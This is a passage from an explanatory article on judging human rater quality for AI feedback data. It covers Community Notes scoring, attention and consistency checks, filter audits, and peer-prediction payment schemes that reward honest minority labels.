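They also prove that a "not helpful" rating can sometimes raise a note's score. If the raters' values are fixed, finding the score is like drawing the best straight line through a plot of ratings against viewpoints and reading its height at viewpoint zero. When everyone on one side approves, a rejection from someone further out on the same side can tilt the line and raise its height at zero. Wojtowicz and colleagues' proof that honesty is the best strategy requires that extra support never count against an option, so it doesn't apply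 here.

### Manipulation and conformity in real ratings

Some people do try to suppress notes. Columbia Journalism Review's *As Tech Companies Further Embrace Community Notes* describes a Telegram channel whose owner asked more than 160,000 subscribers to rate a note as not helpful. The note had already earned helpful status and lost it after about a day. The investigation found at least twenty similar appeals by this channel and another. The owner's appeal may not have caused the note to lose its status, though, because *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) found that 30.2% of displayed notes later lose their helpful status.

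Rewarding agreement may also make raters hide their dissent. In September 2022, X began tying permission to write notes to how often a person's ratings matched the final labels. Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing the Auditors*, compared ratings before and after this change. The share of raters on the minority side of the viewpoint scale fell from 41.6% to 36.2%. Among 1,202 raters active in both periods, the correlation between how well a note matched a rater's viewpoint and how they rated it fell from 0.79 to 0.53. This suggests that raters misreported towards the majority rather than exaggerating their disagreement with it. But X also relaxed its definition of helpfulness at about that time, so the new rule may not explain the whole change.

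Alimohammadi and colleagues propose giving more weight to raters whose ratings are predictable from their viewpoint and leniency, whether or not they agree with the majority. In *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*, Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026) object that the most predictable raters include pure partisans and people who always give the same answer. On 45 million real ratings, they found that similar weights favoured raters with extreme viewpoints.

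Their alternative subtracts the effects of leniency and viewpoint from a rater's ratings, then weights her by how closely the remainder follows the notes' helpfulness scores. When they replaced some people's ratings with partisan, random or constant ones, those people typically received about half the weight of honest raters. In simulated attacks by coordinated groups, the targeted notes' scores moved 8% to 39% less with this method, depending on the size of the groups.

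This method could penalise honest dissent that doesn't follow the main political division. Goyal and colleagues answer that an expert who spots an error will regain influence once others recognise the error. That is a good answer for factual disagreements, but a minority with different values may never persuade the others.

### What carries over to rating AI outputs

Developers could fit the same equation to ratings of chatbot replies. The leniency term would absorb much of the effect of a fixed spammer who calls every reply helpful, a type that agreement-based filters often miss. Random spammers would be harder to handle. Because their answers follow no viewpoint, the software would place them near the middle of the scale, where new raters also start. Goyal and colleagues point out that a rater in this position appears neutral and has the most influence on the score. Developers would also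 need many ratings from each person. The early Community Notes data had a median of eight per rater, and *Birdwatch* describes the resulting estimates as noisy.

Developers who assign items to raters have an advantage over X, because their raters can't seek out particular replies to mark down. Public leaderboards that rank chatbots by visitors' votes are more vulnerable to manipulation, and Selvam and colleagues cite research showing that strategic voting can inflate a model's rank.

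The main limitation is that the method measures common ground and doesn't represent a minority's own view. In the worked example, the one-sided note scores 0.28, and a developer can learn little from that score about what either side thinks of the note. The full equation predicts a rating of 0.96 from a rater at −0.5 and 0.27 from a rater at 0.5. X uses this difference only to discount one-sided support, but a developer could keep both predictions.

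Even then, a single scale captures only the largest division among raters. If raters disagree mainly along political lines, the equation may treat a small community's objection to a stereotype as noise. *Two Fault Lines* fits two scales to real ratings, but Selvam and colleagues warn that extra scales may pick up differences over writing style, tone or humour instead of meaningful divisions.

X can also leave a divisive note unpublished, while a chatbot has to give the user some reply, even if only a refusal. A chatbot trained on the shared score alone would learn to prefer replies that both sides accept. Information that only a minority needs, such as advice on grants for low-income students, could score too low for the chatbot to include it.

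## Checks that do not depend on agreement

Developers can check whether a rater read the item, whether she gives the same answer when shown it again, how long she took and what reasons she gives. None of these checks compares her labels with other people's, so an honest rater who disagrees with the majority can pass them all. But each check also flags some honest raters and misses some kinds of spammer.

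### Control questions

A control question has a known, uncontested answer and tests only whether the rater is paying attention. It might ask what language a reply is in, or tell her to choose "unsure". The right answer doesn't depend on her values, so a wrong answer suggests she didn't read the question.

Suppose a developer inserts five yes-or-no control questions, and careful raters get 2% of them wrong. If raters must answer all five correctly, a rater who guesses at random passes only 3% of the time, but almost 10% of careful raters fail. If the developer allows one mistake, only 0.4% of careful raters fail, but 19% of random guessers pass. The correct answers should also include both yes and no, because a spammer who always clicks "no" passes every question where that is correct.

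Screening raters with a control question about values removes dissenters. For example, a pool of 1,000 raters might include 920 careful raters and 80 spammers who answer by coin flip. The developer uses a joke about a religion as a control question because everyone on the team finds it harmless, but 10% of the careful raters find it harmful. Removing everyone who marks it harmful removes 92 careful raters and about 40 spammers, so about 70% of those removed are careful raters. Allowing one mistake in five control questions protects careful raters who slip, because their slips are scattered across questions. If all five questions are similar jokes, the allowance does little for dissenters, who will probably object to the other four too.

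In *Towards Cross-lingual Values Judgment*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) sort topics in a way that could help developers choose control questions. They separate consensus issues, which recognised law, science or ethical convention has settled, from pluralism issues, which have no single standard. They also separate global issues from regional ones, because a question that is settled in one country may be contested in another. They had a language model judge 500 answers about public issues while playing people from ten countries, and its judgments differed on more than 10% of the answers for every pair of countries. This is weak evidence about real people, because the model only simulated them. But even a real consensus leaves some people out, so asking raters what the text says is safer than asking whether it is acceptable.

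Passing a control question shows only that the rater read that question. Fleisig and colleagues cite research showing that genuine raters sometimes fail attention checks for innocent reasons, and chatbots can pass many of these checks.

### Repeated items

Showing a rater the same item twice tests whether her label reflects a stable judgment. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, explain why this works. They write the label that rater i believes is right for item j as

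μ_ij = μ_j + δ_ij

Here μ_j is the interpretation that raters share, and δ_ij is this rater's stable departure from it. The label she gives may differ from μ_ij because of passing influences such as fatigue or distraction. Two raters may disagree because of their stable views or a passing influence, but when one rater contradicts herself, a passing influence is the more likely cause because her stable view is the same both times.

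A dissenter whom an agreement-based filter would rank last can therefore do well on repeated items. If she repeats her label 90% of the time and the developer requires eight matches on ten repeated items, she passes 93% of the time, compared with 5.5% for a rater who labels by coin flip. With 20 repeated items and a pass mark of 15, the dissenter passes 99% of the time and the coin-flipper 2%.

Random spammers are harder to catch if they favour one answer. A rater who picks "harmless" nine times in ten without reading will give the same answer to a repeated item 82% of the time by chance, and a fixed spammer will do so every time.

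There is some evidence that people agree with themselves more than with each other. In *Ambiguous Images With Human Judgments for Robust Visual Event Classification* (2022), six raters judged some of the images again after five months. Their first and second ratings had a correlation of 0.79, compared with about 0.67 between different raters. *XPASS-Vis* (Hayashi, Takahara and colleagues, 2026) asked people to rate the beauty of about 650 artworks, fashion photographs and landscape videos, and showed 36 of them twice. Among the raters it kept, the correlation between first and second ratings was 0.57 to 0.59, while a measure of agreement between raters was 0.19 to 0.24. The two statistics aren't strictly comparable, but the gap suggests that much of the disagreement was stable personal taste.

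The same figures show that honest people can be inconsistent. Even after filtering, the two ratings of the same item differed by an average of 0.7 to 0.8 points on a seven-point scale. A strict cut-off would remove many people who were paying attention but had no settled view or had changed their minds. It could also shift the recorded opinion, because less consistent raters may hold different views. In the PluriHarms ratings, the less consistent half of the raters were also more lenient. But if the developer repeats items too soon, raters may just remember their first answers.

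### Response times and answer patterns

Very fast answers suggest that a rater didn't read the item. Hayashi and colleagues did the task themselves to find a reasonable minimum time, and settled on 10 seconds for a picture and 30 for a video. They excluded anyone faster than this on more than 20% of the items in any category. They also deleted 3,254 fast answers, whoever had given them.

*PhyGround* (Lin, Akbari and colleagues, 2026) collected ratings of how well AI-generated videos obey the laws of physics. It treated a median time under 30 seconds per video as suspicious, and a median under ten seconds as too short for any deliberate judgment. It also recorded whether each rater had played the videos at all.

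The time annotators take can also show whether their disagreement comes from haste. Lin and colleagues found that people spent the most time on the videos they disagreed about most, whereas haste would have produced the opposite pattern.

A speed check can remove experienced raters and people who recognise a problem at once. A member of a community may identify a slur in two seconds, while an outsider has to reread the reply. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that some careful people work fast, and that their counter sometimes failed to record that a video had been played. Spammers can avoid the check by leaving the page open.

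Checking answer patterns catches spammers who pass a consistency test by giving every item the same label. But an honest rater can also give the same answer many times in a row when most replies are harmless. If she would call 5% of replies harmful, the chance that she labels every reply "harmless" is 36% for 20 replies, 8% for 50 and 0.6% for 100. A developer therefore needs a long and varied set of items before treating a constant answer as a warning sign. Even then, the check will remove a person who sincerely believes that words alone never cause harm.

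Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025), in *Whose View of Safety?*, handled this problem by inspecting suspicious cases by hand. Their raters judged whether AI-generated images were harmful. The researchers looked at five attention checks, total time, the number of written comments, inconsistent answers and an unusually large number of "not harmful" ratings. Raters could also answer "unsure", so those without an opinion didn't have to guess. Frequent use of such an option doesn't prove low effort. *The Structure of Disagreement in Emotion Annotation* (2026) points out that an "unclear" response is an explicit statement that the rater couldn't make the judgment.

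### Written reasons

Asking raters to explain their labels gives the developer more to examine. *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) used explanations to separate mistakes from real differences in interpretation. For each of 500 pairs of texts, three master's students and one of the researchers each decided whether the second text followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. They could choose more than one label but had to explain each choice in a sentence.

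At least a month later, the same four people saw all the explanations for each pair, including their own, without names, and judged whether each explanation made sense for its label. Weber-Genzel and colleagues counted a label as an error if none of the people who had chosen it upheld their own explanation.

In one pair, the first text stated that a newspaper's price for preprints might be as low as 5 or 6 cents, and the second that preprints can cost as much as $5. One rater thought the second text followed from the first, one thought it contradicted the first, and two thought it did neither. The raters who chose "follows" and "contradicts" later rejected their own explanations, so both labels counted as errors, although two of the other raters had accepted the explanation for "contradicts". The two who chose "neither" stood by their reasons.

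The raters wrote 1,933 explanations and upheld 88.6% of their own. By this test, 129 of the 878 distinct labels (15%) were errors, and 37.6% of the text pairs had at least one error. Removing the errors lowered the average from 1.76 labels per pair to 1.5, so real variation remained. These error rates are probably higher than usual because the researchers drew the pairs from a collection that earlier raters had disagreed about.

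The results also show that a label's rarity is a poor guide to whether it is an error. A hundred crowd workers had previously labelled the same pairs. Of the 100 labels in the study that were least popular with those workers, only 35 were errors. For each of the other 65, at least one person who had chosen the label still stood by it a month or more later.

Using the other raters' verdicts instead would bring back the problem with agreement-based filters. The other three raters, deciding by majority, rejected 332 explanations, while the writers rejected only 221 of their own. Even the writers' verdicts aren't fully independent, because seeing the other explanations may have led some writers to give in to the majority.

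Chew and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that the two kinds of "error" have different causes. The odds that a label departed from the consensus were about nine times higher for ambiguous pairs. The odds that a rater rejected her own label were about a third lower for those pairs, and depended much more on the rater than on what she was reading. This supports using self-rejection to assess raters, but the result may not generalise because there were only four raters. Another limitation is that the researchers identified the ambiguous pairs from the labels themselves.

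The method takes a lot of work. Each person spent about 26 hours on the first round and 15 on the second, or about 20 minutes per pair for the whole team. *EVADE* (Zuo, Plank and Peng, 2025) tried to reduce this work by having language models write and judge the explanations. Three of the four models tested could justify all three labels for every pair, so a plausible explanation does not prove that anyone holds the view. When the models judged their own explanations, they rejected an average of 16.8% even under the most lenient set-up, compared with 11.4% for the human raters. Zuo and colleagues warn that models could pass on their own biases and marginalise minority perspectives.

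They also found that removing the errors identified by the human raters didn't help a classifier predict how 100 crowd workers would label new pairs. The measured mismatch grew from 0.17 to 0.25. Crowd workers make mistakes too, so their labels aren't a perfect standard, but the result could also mean that some raters had withdrawn reasonable labels.

Value judgments may produce a different mix of error and opinion. In *ToxiREX*, Schouten, Markov and Vossen (2026) had three expert raters review their disagreements about what 47 English Reddit comments implied. Depending on the question, the raters attributed disagreement to error in 2% to 21% of comments. Most of the other disagreements involved compatible answers or different but valid readings. However, the sample included only comments that all three had agreed were potentially toxic, so it can't show how often error causes disagreement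 about whether a comment is toxic.

A cheaper option is to ask raters to highlight the words that led to their decision. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) examines posts that some raters labelled "hateful" and others "offensive". It measures the overlap between two raters' highlights as the number of words both highlighted divided by the number either highlighted. Overlap averaged 0.59 for raters who chose different labels and 0.57 for those who chose the same one, so the dissenters had apparently noticed the same words and judged them differently. However, a careless rater could also match other raters' highlights by marking the most obvious slur, so highlights are better evidence of attention when the harm is subtle.

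### Requiring several warning signs

Combining checks protects honest raters if the checks tend to fail different people. If two checks each wrongly flag 5% of honest raters, and their mistakes are independent, only 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%, will fail both. When the mistakes are correlated, the share is

p² + ρp(1 − p)

where p is the error rate of each check and ρ is the correlation. With a correlation of 0.3, it rises from 0.25% to 1.7%. Speed and constant answers are likely to be correlated in this way, because an honest rater who finds most replies harmless will also get through them quickly.

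Requiring more warning signs also lets more spammers through. The table shows the results for 1,000 raters, 80 of them spammers, if each check catches 60% of spammers and wrongly flags 5% of honest raters. Spammers' failures on different checks are independent throughout.

| Who is removed | Spammers removed (of 80) | Honest raters removed (of 920) |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone who fails a single check | 48 | 46 |
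| Anyone who fails either of two checks | 67 | 90 |
| Anyone who fails both, independent mistakes | 29 | 2 |
| Anyone who fails both, correlation of 0.3 | 29 | 15 |
| Anyone who fails at least two of three, independent mistakes | 52 | 7 |

Removing raters who fail two of three checks works better than relying on a single check, because it catches slightly more spammers and removes far fewer honest people.

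Lin and colleagues state that they removed people only when several signals were abnormal. Their four signals were

- nearly identical scores across all videos;
- the same score on every question about a video, such as those on gravity and collisions;
- an average difference of more than 1.8 points from other people's scores, on a five-point scale;
- very short viewing times or videos that the person never played.

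The procedure did not remove anyone for disagreement alone, because honest raters can be strict or lenient. It still cut the number of raters from 459 to 352 (23%).

Constant or nearly constant scores caused the most removals. Lin and colleagues describe the four signals as mutually independent, but a person who gives every video a 3 on every question triggers the first two, so the same habit is counted twice. The removals were probably still justified, since each person gave about 80 scores on average and few honest people would make all of them identical.

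Using disagreement as one of several signals also makes dissenters more likely to be removed. Suppose the developer removes people who both disagree with the others and work fast, and 5% of honest raters work fast. A dissenter always triggers the disagreement signal, so her risk of removal is 5%. For an honest rater who triggers that signal only 5% of the time, the risk is 0.25%. The rule is 20 times as likely to remove the dissenter, even though it never removes anyone for disagreement alone. Leaving disagreement out of the combination avoids this.

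Hayashi and colleagues took the opposite approach and excluded anyone who failed any of three checks, but they set most of the cut-offs far from the average. The first check measured how widely a person's repeated ratings differed, and the second measured how often they gave their most frequent score. Each flagged anyone more than 2.5 standard deviations above the group's average in any of the three image categories, which makes six tests in total. With a bell-shaped distribution, each test would flag 0.6% of people, and all six would flag about 4% if they were independent. The third check was the fixed limit on fast answers. The three checks together removed 16 of 145 raters, or 11%.

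A cut-off based on the group's average and standard deviation is less effective when spam is common, because careless raters raise both and can more easily stay below the cut-off.

### Auditing a filter

A developer can test whether a filter is removing opinions by comparing removal rates between groups of raters, then comparing each group's labels before and after filtering. These comparisons are worth making even when the filter uses signs such as speed and constant answers. The manual check on DICES-350, the chatbot safety dataset, used such signs and removed men almost three times as often as women. If sex had made no difference, a gap that large would have occurred by chance less than 5% of the time.

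Such a gap doesn't prove that the filter is unfair, because the men may have been more careless, and groups that attract impostors should have higher removal rates. To find out, the developer has to look at the answers of the people who were removed. If their labels varied sensibly with the content and stayed the same on repeated items, the filter probably removed them for their opinions.

Equal removal rates can be misleading too. Suppose a filter removes 10% of every group. In one community of 100 raters, 60 call a reply harmful, and all ten raters removed are among those 60. The share who call it harmful then falls from 60% to 56%, but a table of removal rates would not show this change.

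A developer can compare a filter's effect with the effect of removing people at random. Lin and colleagues found that their quality checks shifted the average scores of the video models by 0.059 points, while removing 20% of people at random shifted them by 0.025 and removing 30% shifted them by 0.033. The people removed by the checks had therefore scored the videos differently from the rest. Removing spammers should have this effect, but removing dissenters would too, so a developer should treat a large shift as a reason to inspect the removed labels.

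Higher agreement after filtering is weaker evidence that the filter worked than it looks. In *The Structure of Disagreement in Emotion Annotation*, one rater assigned a core emotion to only 184 of 1,677 texts. Restricting the comparison to texts she had labelled raised her measured agreement with two other raters about fivefold. The higher figure applies only to those texts and shouldn't replace the original.

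Developers can make these comparisons only if they keep the labels they filter out. Aroyo et al. and Rastogi et al. excluded flagged raters from their main results but kept them in the released data, so other researchers can test a different filter or restore people who were wrongly excluded. Few datasets are released this way, so Fleisig et al. had only two to test.

### What a deliberate misreporter can pass

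A rater who lies to influence a model can pass all of these checks. She reads the items carefully because she needs to know which ones matter to her cause, so she answers control questions correctly and takes a normal amount of time. If she follows a simple rule, such as calling every criticism of her party harmful, she will also give the same labels when items are repeated. Her answers vary because she has no reason to lie about items that don't affect her aims.

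Asking for written reasons won't stop a strategic misreporter either. The two-round method of Weber-Genzel and colleagues depends on people being willing to admit their mistakes, but someone who can argue for a false label can defend the same argument a month later. The checks might catch a liar who forgets her earlier answers or changes tactics partway through. They also make it harder to use many automated accounts that answer without reading. An honest rater who is tired or in a hurry is still more likely to fail them than a careful misreporter is.

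## Paying raters so that honest minority answers are rewarded

Developers can also try to make honest labels pay better than dishonest or careless ones. The simplest scheme pays a rater whenever her label matches that of a randomly chosen peer who judged the same item. This gives her a reason to read the item, but also a reason to hide dissent. Suppose she finds a reply harmful and expects 80% of the others to call it fine. If a match earns 10 cents, she can expect 2 cents for saying "harmful" and 8 cents for saying "fine".

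Zhang, Pennock and colleagues (2025) state in *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* that paying raters for agreement rewards honesty only if each rater believes her own answer is also her peer's most likely answer. A rater who knows her answer is in the minority doesn't believe this.

### Raters who give the answer they think is expected

Crowd workers can feel the same pressure without any formal scheme, because customers can reject their work and refuse to pay. Hettiachchi, Holcombe-James and colleagues, in *How Crowd Worker Factors Influence Subjective Annotations*, interviewed nine MTurk workers about labelling hate speech against women. Most put the instructions ahead of their own views. One called being subjective "a big no-no" because many customers refuse to pay for subjective answers. Another, with a long record on the platform, felt secure enough to give his own view.

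Raters who follow instructions aren't necessarily guessing, though, and a developer may want them to apply a written definition. One worker said he would use his own idea of hate speech if the instructions didn't define it. The interviews are therefore better evidence of a motive to conform than of false labels. Munir, Mah and colleagues (2026) go further in *The Consensus Trap*, concluding from a review of 346 papers that the threat of non-payment leads workers in the Global South to suppress their own cultural views and guess what the customer wants. The Community Notes data also suggest that raters conform, since ratings moved towards the majority after X began rewarding agreement.

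Hettiachchi and colleagues mention an earlier experiment in which workers labelled statements more consistently when asked to answer as they thought most others would. Paying raters for agreement encourages them to do the same, so it could raise agreement while making the labels a worse record of what raters think.

### Peer prediction

In 2005 Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser proposed paying people based on how well their answers predict a peer's answer, rather than whether the two match. Their method, peer prediction, requires the developer to know how raters' answers are related.

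Suppose nobody finds half of the replies harmful, and one rater in five finds each of the others harmful. A rater who finds a reply harmful knows that it belongs to the second half, so she expects 20% of her peers to agree. A rater who finds a reply fine can't tell which half it belongs to, and expects about 9% of peers to call it harmful. The developer uses each rater's label to make the matching forecast, and pays her

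log P(peer's answer | her answer)

If the dissenter says "harmful", she scores log 0.2, or −1.61, when her peer agrees and log 0.8, or −0.22, when he says "fine". If she says "fine", she scores −2.42 when her peer says "harmful" and −0.09 when he agrees. She expects her peer to say "harmful" 20% of the time, so her expected score is −0.50 if she honestly says "harmful" and −0.56 if she lies. The developer can add a constant to make the payments positive.

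Under logarithmic scoring, a forecaster gets the best average score by stating the probabilities she believes. A dissenter does best by giving her honest label because that label leads the developer to the forecast she would make herself.

### The Bayesian truth serum

Developers rarely know these probabilities in advance. Drazen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, published in 2004, gets round this by asking each rater for her own answer and for a prediction of how many others will give each answer. A rater who gives answer k scores

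log(x_k / ȳ_k) + Σ_j x_j log(y_j / x_j)

Here x_k is the share of raters who gave answer k, ȳ_k is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions for that answer, and y_j is her prediction for answer j. The second part rewards accurate predictions. It is 0 if she predicts every share exactly and negative otherwise, and the developer can choose its weight.

The first part rewards answers that are more common than people predicted. If 20% of raters call a reply harmful and the average prediction was 10%, each of them earns log(20/10), or 0.69. The other 80% each earn log(80/90), or −0.12.

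The example of the two kinds of reply would produce numbers close to these. The dissenters predict 20% and the rest predict 9%, so the average prediction is a little over 10%. People who hold a view generally expect it to be more common than other people do, so each rater should expect the average prediction to underestimate how common her own answer is.

The method doesn't reward an answer just for being in the minority. If only 5% of raters had called the reply harmful, they would have earned log(5/10), or −0.69. Prelec's proof relies on a large number of raters, although later versions of the method work with small groups. Raters also take longer to label each item because they have to predict everyone else's answers.

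### Paying more for rare agreements

Kamble, Marn and colleagues (2018), in *A Truth Serum for Large-Scale Evaluations*, avoid the extra question by returning to pay for agreement and changing the prices. A rater who matches her peer on answer y earns

K / √P(y, y)

where P(y, y) is the probability that two raters of the same item both give that answer, and K sets the level of pay. Two raters both say "harmful" on 2% of replies in the example and both say "fine" on 82%. If K is 10 cents, a match on "harmful" pays 71 cents and a match on "fine" pays 11 cents. The dissenter can therefore expect 14 cents for honesty (20% of 71) and 9 cents for lying (80% of 11).

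The square root makes this work for any pair of answers. Honesty pays at least as well as switching from y to y′ if

√(P(y, y) × P(y′, y′)) ≥ P(y, y′)

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality guarantees this when all raters' answers to an item are independent draws from the same distribution. Here the left side is 0.13 and the right side is 0.08. The developer can estimate the probabilities from other items by checking how often two raters agree on each answer, so each rater needs to label only one item.

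### When everyone repeats the same answer

A payment scheme can reward honesty when others are honest and still pay more if everyone stops reading. Kamble and colleagues note that the 2005 method has this weakness. In the example, honest raters average −0.32, but if they all answer "fine" every time, each scores −0.09 and nobody gains by being the only honest rater.

One solution is correlated agreement, a rule from 2016 that Zhang and colleagues describe. A rater gains one point if her label matches her peer's on the same item and loses one if it matches the peer's label on a different item. A rater who always says "fine" therefore averages zero. The dissenter's "harmful" matches her peer 20% of the time on that reply and 10% of the time on other replies, so honesty earns her 0.10 points on average. Saying "fine" would match 80% of the time on that reply and 90% on others, for an average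 of −0.10.

The table compares average scores under four rules. The first two columns assume that the other raters are honest, and K is 1.

| Rule | Dissenter says "harmful" | Dissenter says "fine" | All raters honest | All raters always say "fine" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay for agreement | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Peer prediction | −0.50 | −0.56 | −0.32 | −0.09 |
| Square-root rule | 1.41 | 0.88 | 1.05 | 1.00 |
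| Correlated agreement | 0.10 | −0.10 | 0.02 | 0 |

Kamble and colleagues prove that, with enough items, raters who all adopt the same strategy cannot earn appreciably more than they would by answering honestly under the square-root rule. But when dissent is rare, honest raters earn only slightly more than raters who stop reading, 1.05 to 1.00 in this case, and those who stop reading also save time.

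### Dissenters without company

These rules protect a dissenter only if her view helps to predict other people's views. Kamble and colleagues assume a homogeneous population and say that rewarding honesty is harder, and sometimes impossible, when answers depend strongly on who is answering. If one person loves action films and another loves dramas, neither one's rating of a film helps much to predict the other's.

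Correlated agreement can rank a dissenter below a spammer, as Cohen's kappa does, because both subtract chance agreement. In the earlier example of ten raters, the dissenter alone objected to the stereotypes and alone accepted the swearing. If the developer pairs her with an ordinary rater, she gets −0.13 per item, while the spammer who always clicked "harmless" gets 0.

Kamble and colleagues suggest asking preliminary questions, sorting raters into groups of similar people, and comparing each rater with her own group. A rater with a minority view would then profit from labeling honestly if two others in her group shared her objections. But raters could also earn more by claiming to belong to whichever group's answers they find easiest to predict.

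### When groups have different expectations

Both of the older methods also assume that raters would form the same expectations if they had the same information. Under peer prediction, the developer forecasts that 20% of peers will agree with anyone who says "harmful". A dissenter who thinks the true figure is below about 14% expects to earn more by saying "fine". Members of a small community could easily think the figure is that low if they believe that outsiders rarely notice a stereotype.

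The Bayesian truth serum can fail when raters overestimate how common a minority answer is. If publicity about a controversy leads them to predict 30% for an answer that only 20% give, that answer earns log(20/30), or −0.41, and the majority's answer earns log(80/70), or 0.13. A rater who holds the minority view and expects this would score higher by reporting the majority's answer.

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, prove a theorem that partly repairs the problem. Their method adds a separate set of experts, who predict one participant's answer before and after seeing another's. The second participant, the source, earns

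log P(target's answer | source's answer) − log P(target's answer)

If everyone shares the same expectations, honesty is an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium pays more. If expectations differ, a version that averages the experts' forecasts can still make honesty approximately the best strategy. This requires many participants and experts, whose expectations must be representative draws from the same population. Lies aimed at particular people's beliefs then lose their advantage.

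The proof requires large numbers of participants and experts. Suppose that one person's answer can change the probability of another's by a factor of at most 2.7, and that people's own estimates also differ by at most that factor. The formula then requires about 2,800 of each group for a 95% probability that a person gains less than 0.05 by lying. Smaller groups may do well enough in practice, but most datasets have only a few raters per item. Qiu and colleagues tested the method on language models, so their results don't show how people would respond to it.

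### Paying raters who dislike risk

The calculations so far compare average pay, but individual payments can vary widely. Under the square-root rule with K at 10 cents, the dissenter chooses between a 20% chance of 71 cents and an 80% chance of 11 cents. Someone who relies on this income might choose the second option even though it pays less on average. A bonus for passing a fixed score could have the same effect if frequent small matches are a safer way to reach that score.

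Zhang and colleagues look for rules that are stochastically dominant, meaning that a rater is at least as likely to reach any given score by being honest as by lying. A rater who prefers more money to less then has no reason to lie, whatever her attitude to risk. They find that no existing rule has this property without strong assumptions about how raters' answers are related.

A developer can turn scores into lottery tickets for a fixed prize, so that only a rater's chance of winning matters. Suppose the prize is 71 cents, a match on "harmful" always wins, and a match on "fine" wins 15.6% of the time. A dissenter who thinks an item is harmful then has a 20% chance of a prize if she says so and a 12.5% chance if she answers "fine". The drawback is that luck hides differences in effort. Over 100 items, a careful rater would win 14.8 prizes on average and a rater who always clicked "fine" would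 win 14.1.

Zhang and colleagues therefore propose enforced agreement, which sets in advance how many of a rater's labels will count as each answer. Suppose the quota for 20 items is ten of each answer. If a rater says "fine" 16 times, the developer switches six of those labels at random and then pays her for matches with her peer, so overusing the majority's answer no longer helps her. The developer could use the switched labels only to calculate pay and keep the originals in the dataset. The stochastic-dominance guarantee covers questions with two possible answers, and it still requires that a peer be more likely to hold a view when the rater holds it.

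### Agreement on rankings

Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement*, apply the idea to raters who rank several replies. A rater earns a point for each pair of replies she orders the same way as a peer, and loses a point for each pair she orders differently. Four replies make six pairs, so agreeing on five scores 5 − 1, or 4. Chen and colleagues prove that honesty is stochastically dominant under this rule.

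The proof assumes that the replies have one underlying order, which each rater sees with some error, so whichever of two replies a rater ranks higher, a peer is more likely than not to agree with her. This is plausible if raters are judging which summary is more accurate. But if a rater prefers reply A and knows that 80% of her peers prefer B, an honest ranking of that pair earns her −0.6 on average and a false one earns 0.6. When raters disagree about values, the rule can therefore reward those in the minority for misreporting, just as paying for agreement does.

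Chen and colleagues also tested the rule on SUSHI, a dataset of people's rankings of ten kinds of sushi. Without paying anyone, they drew groups of 25 real rankings, calculated what each would have earned, and compared this with the earnings of random rankings. The real rankings generally earned more, though not at every level of pay. Swapping neighbouring items at random in one person's ranking steadily lowered that person's average pay.

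This shows that the rule penalises careless rankings, even for matters of taste, but not that it rewards unusual tastes. When peers come at random from the whole population, the ranking that agrees with the most people across all pairs earns at least as much on average as any other. Someone with unusual tastes who knew that ranking could therefore raise her pay by submitting it instead of her own.

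Raters could also coordinate on something irrelevant. If they all ranked chatbot replies by length, they would agree perfectly. Chen and colleagues suggest shuffling and rephrasing the replies for each rater, which stops them from coordinating on position but not on features that rephrasing leaves unchanged.

### Giving accurate raters more weight

Developers can also reward raters with influence instead of money. Hao and Duan (2024), in *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning*, study raters who report how strongly they prefer one reply to another, as a number between 0 and 1. After each round, the developer learns which reply customers preferred and updates every rater's weight:

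new weight = old weight × (1 − α × average squared error)

The error is the gap between the rater's report and the customers' choice, which is coded as 1 or 0. The parameter α controls how fast the weights change. Hao and Duan prove that honest reports maximise a rater's total weight over time and that the system's average loss approaches that of the most accurate rater. They checked the second result with randomly generated preferences.

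The proof of honesty assumes that each rater expects customers to share her preferences. Suppose 20% of customers prefer reply A, and a dissenter who likes A reports 0.9. Her average squared error is 0.65, compared with 0.17 for a rater who reports 0.1. With ten raters and 100 rounds of similar items, the formula that Hao and Duan recommend gives an α of about 0.14. By the last round, the rater who reports 0.1 has about 1,400 times as much weight as the dissenter.

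A dissenter who understands the rule can protect her weight, but only by reporting 0.2, her forecast of the customers' choice, instead of her own view. Weighting by accuracy therefore penalises dissenters whenever accuracy means predicting what most customers like.

*Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (Hao and Duan, 2026) limits its method to questions with a checkable answer, such as whether a road was congested or a radio channel was idle. Road sensors or transmission records later show the correct answer. Raters lose weight under this system for factual mistakes, so the objection about dissent largely disappears. But the method can't be used for questions without a checkable answer, such as whether a joke is offensive.

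### Why pay deters carelessness better than strategy

A developer can change a careless rater's behaviour by paying enough extra for careful work to cover the effort. The cost depends on the payment rule. With K at 10 cents, the square-root rule pays a careful rater 10.5 cents per item and a spammer who always clicks "fine" 9.9 cents. If reading a reply takes 2 cents' worth of a rater's time, K would have to rise to about 38 cents to cover it, and the spammer would still collect almost that much per item. Correlated agreement at $1 a point would pay careful raters 2 cents on average and the spammer nothing.

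It is less clear how strongly real raters respond to such incentives. In the MTurk survey by Huang and colleagues, 73% of workers said that bonuses make them try harder, but some added that this depends on trusting the customer to pay. Very high pay can backfire by attracting spammers, and other workers then rush to finish tasks before the spammers take them all. *Bias in the Loop* (2025) found in an experiment that bonuses for top performers made no meaningful difference to how well people corrected labels suggested by AI. That task had objective answers, so the result may not apply to questions of value.

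A strategic misreporter may accept lower pay to influence the model. Suppose she wants models to be stricter, so she labels replies she considers fine as harmful. Under correlated agreement at $1 a point, each false label costs her about 2.2 cents, so 1,000 of them cost $22, which an advocacy group might consider cheap. The proofs for these payment rules assume that raters care only about their pay, so they don't cover her.

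Coordination can make lying profitable. Suppose a tenth of the replies concern a campaign's cause and the campaigners label all of them harmful. Once the campaigners make up more than about 1.4% of the rater pool, a false "harmful" on those replies earns more than an honest "fine". The threshold is low because honest raters who say "fine" were earning only about a cent per label.

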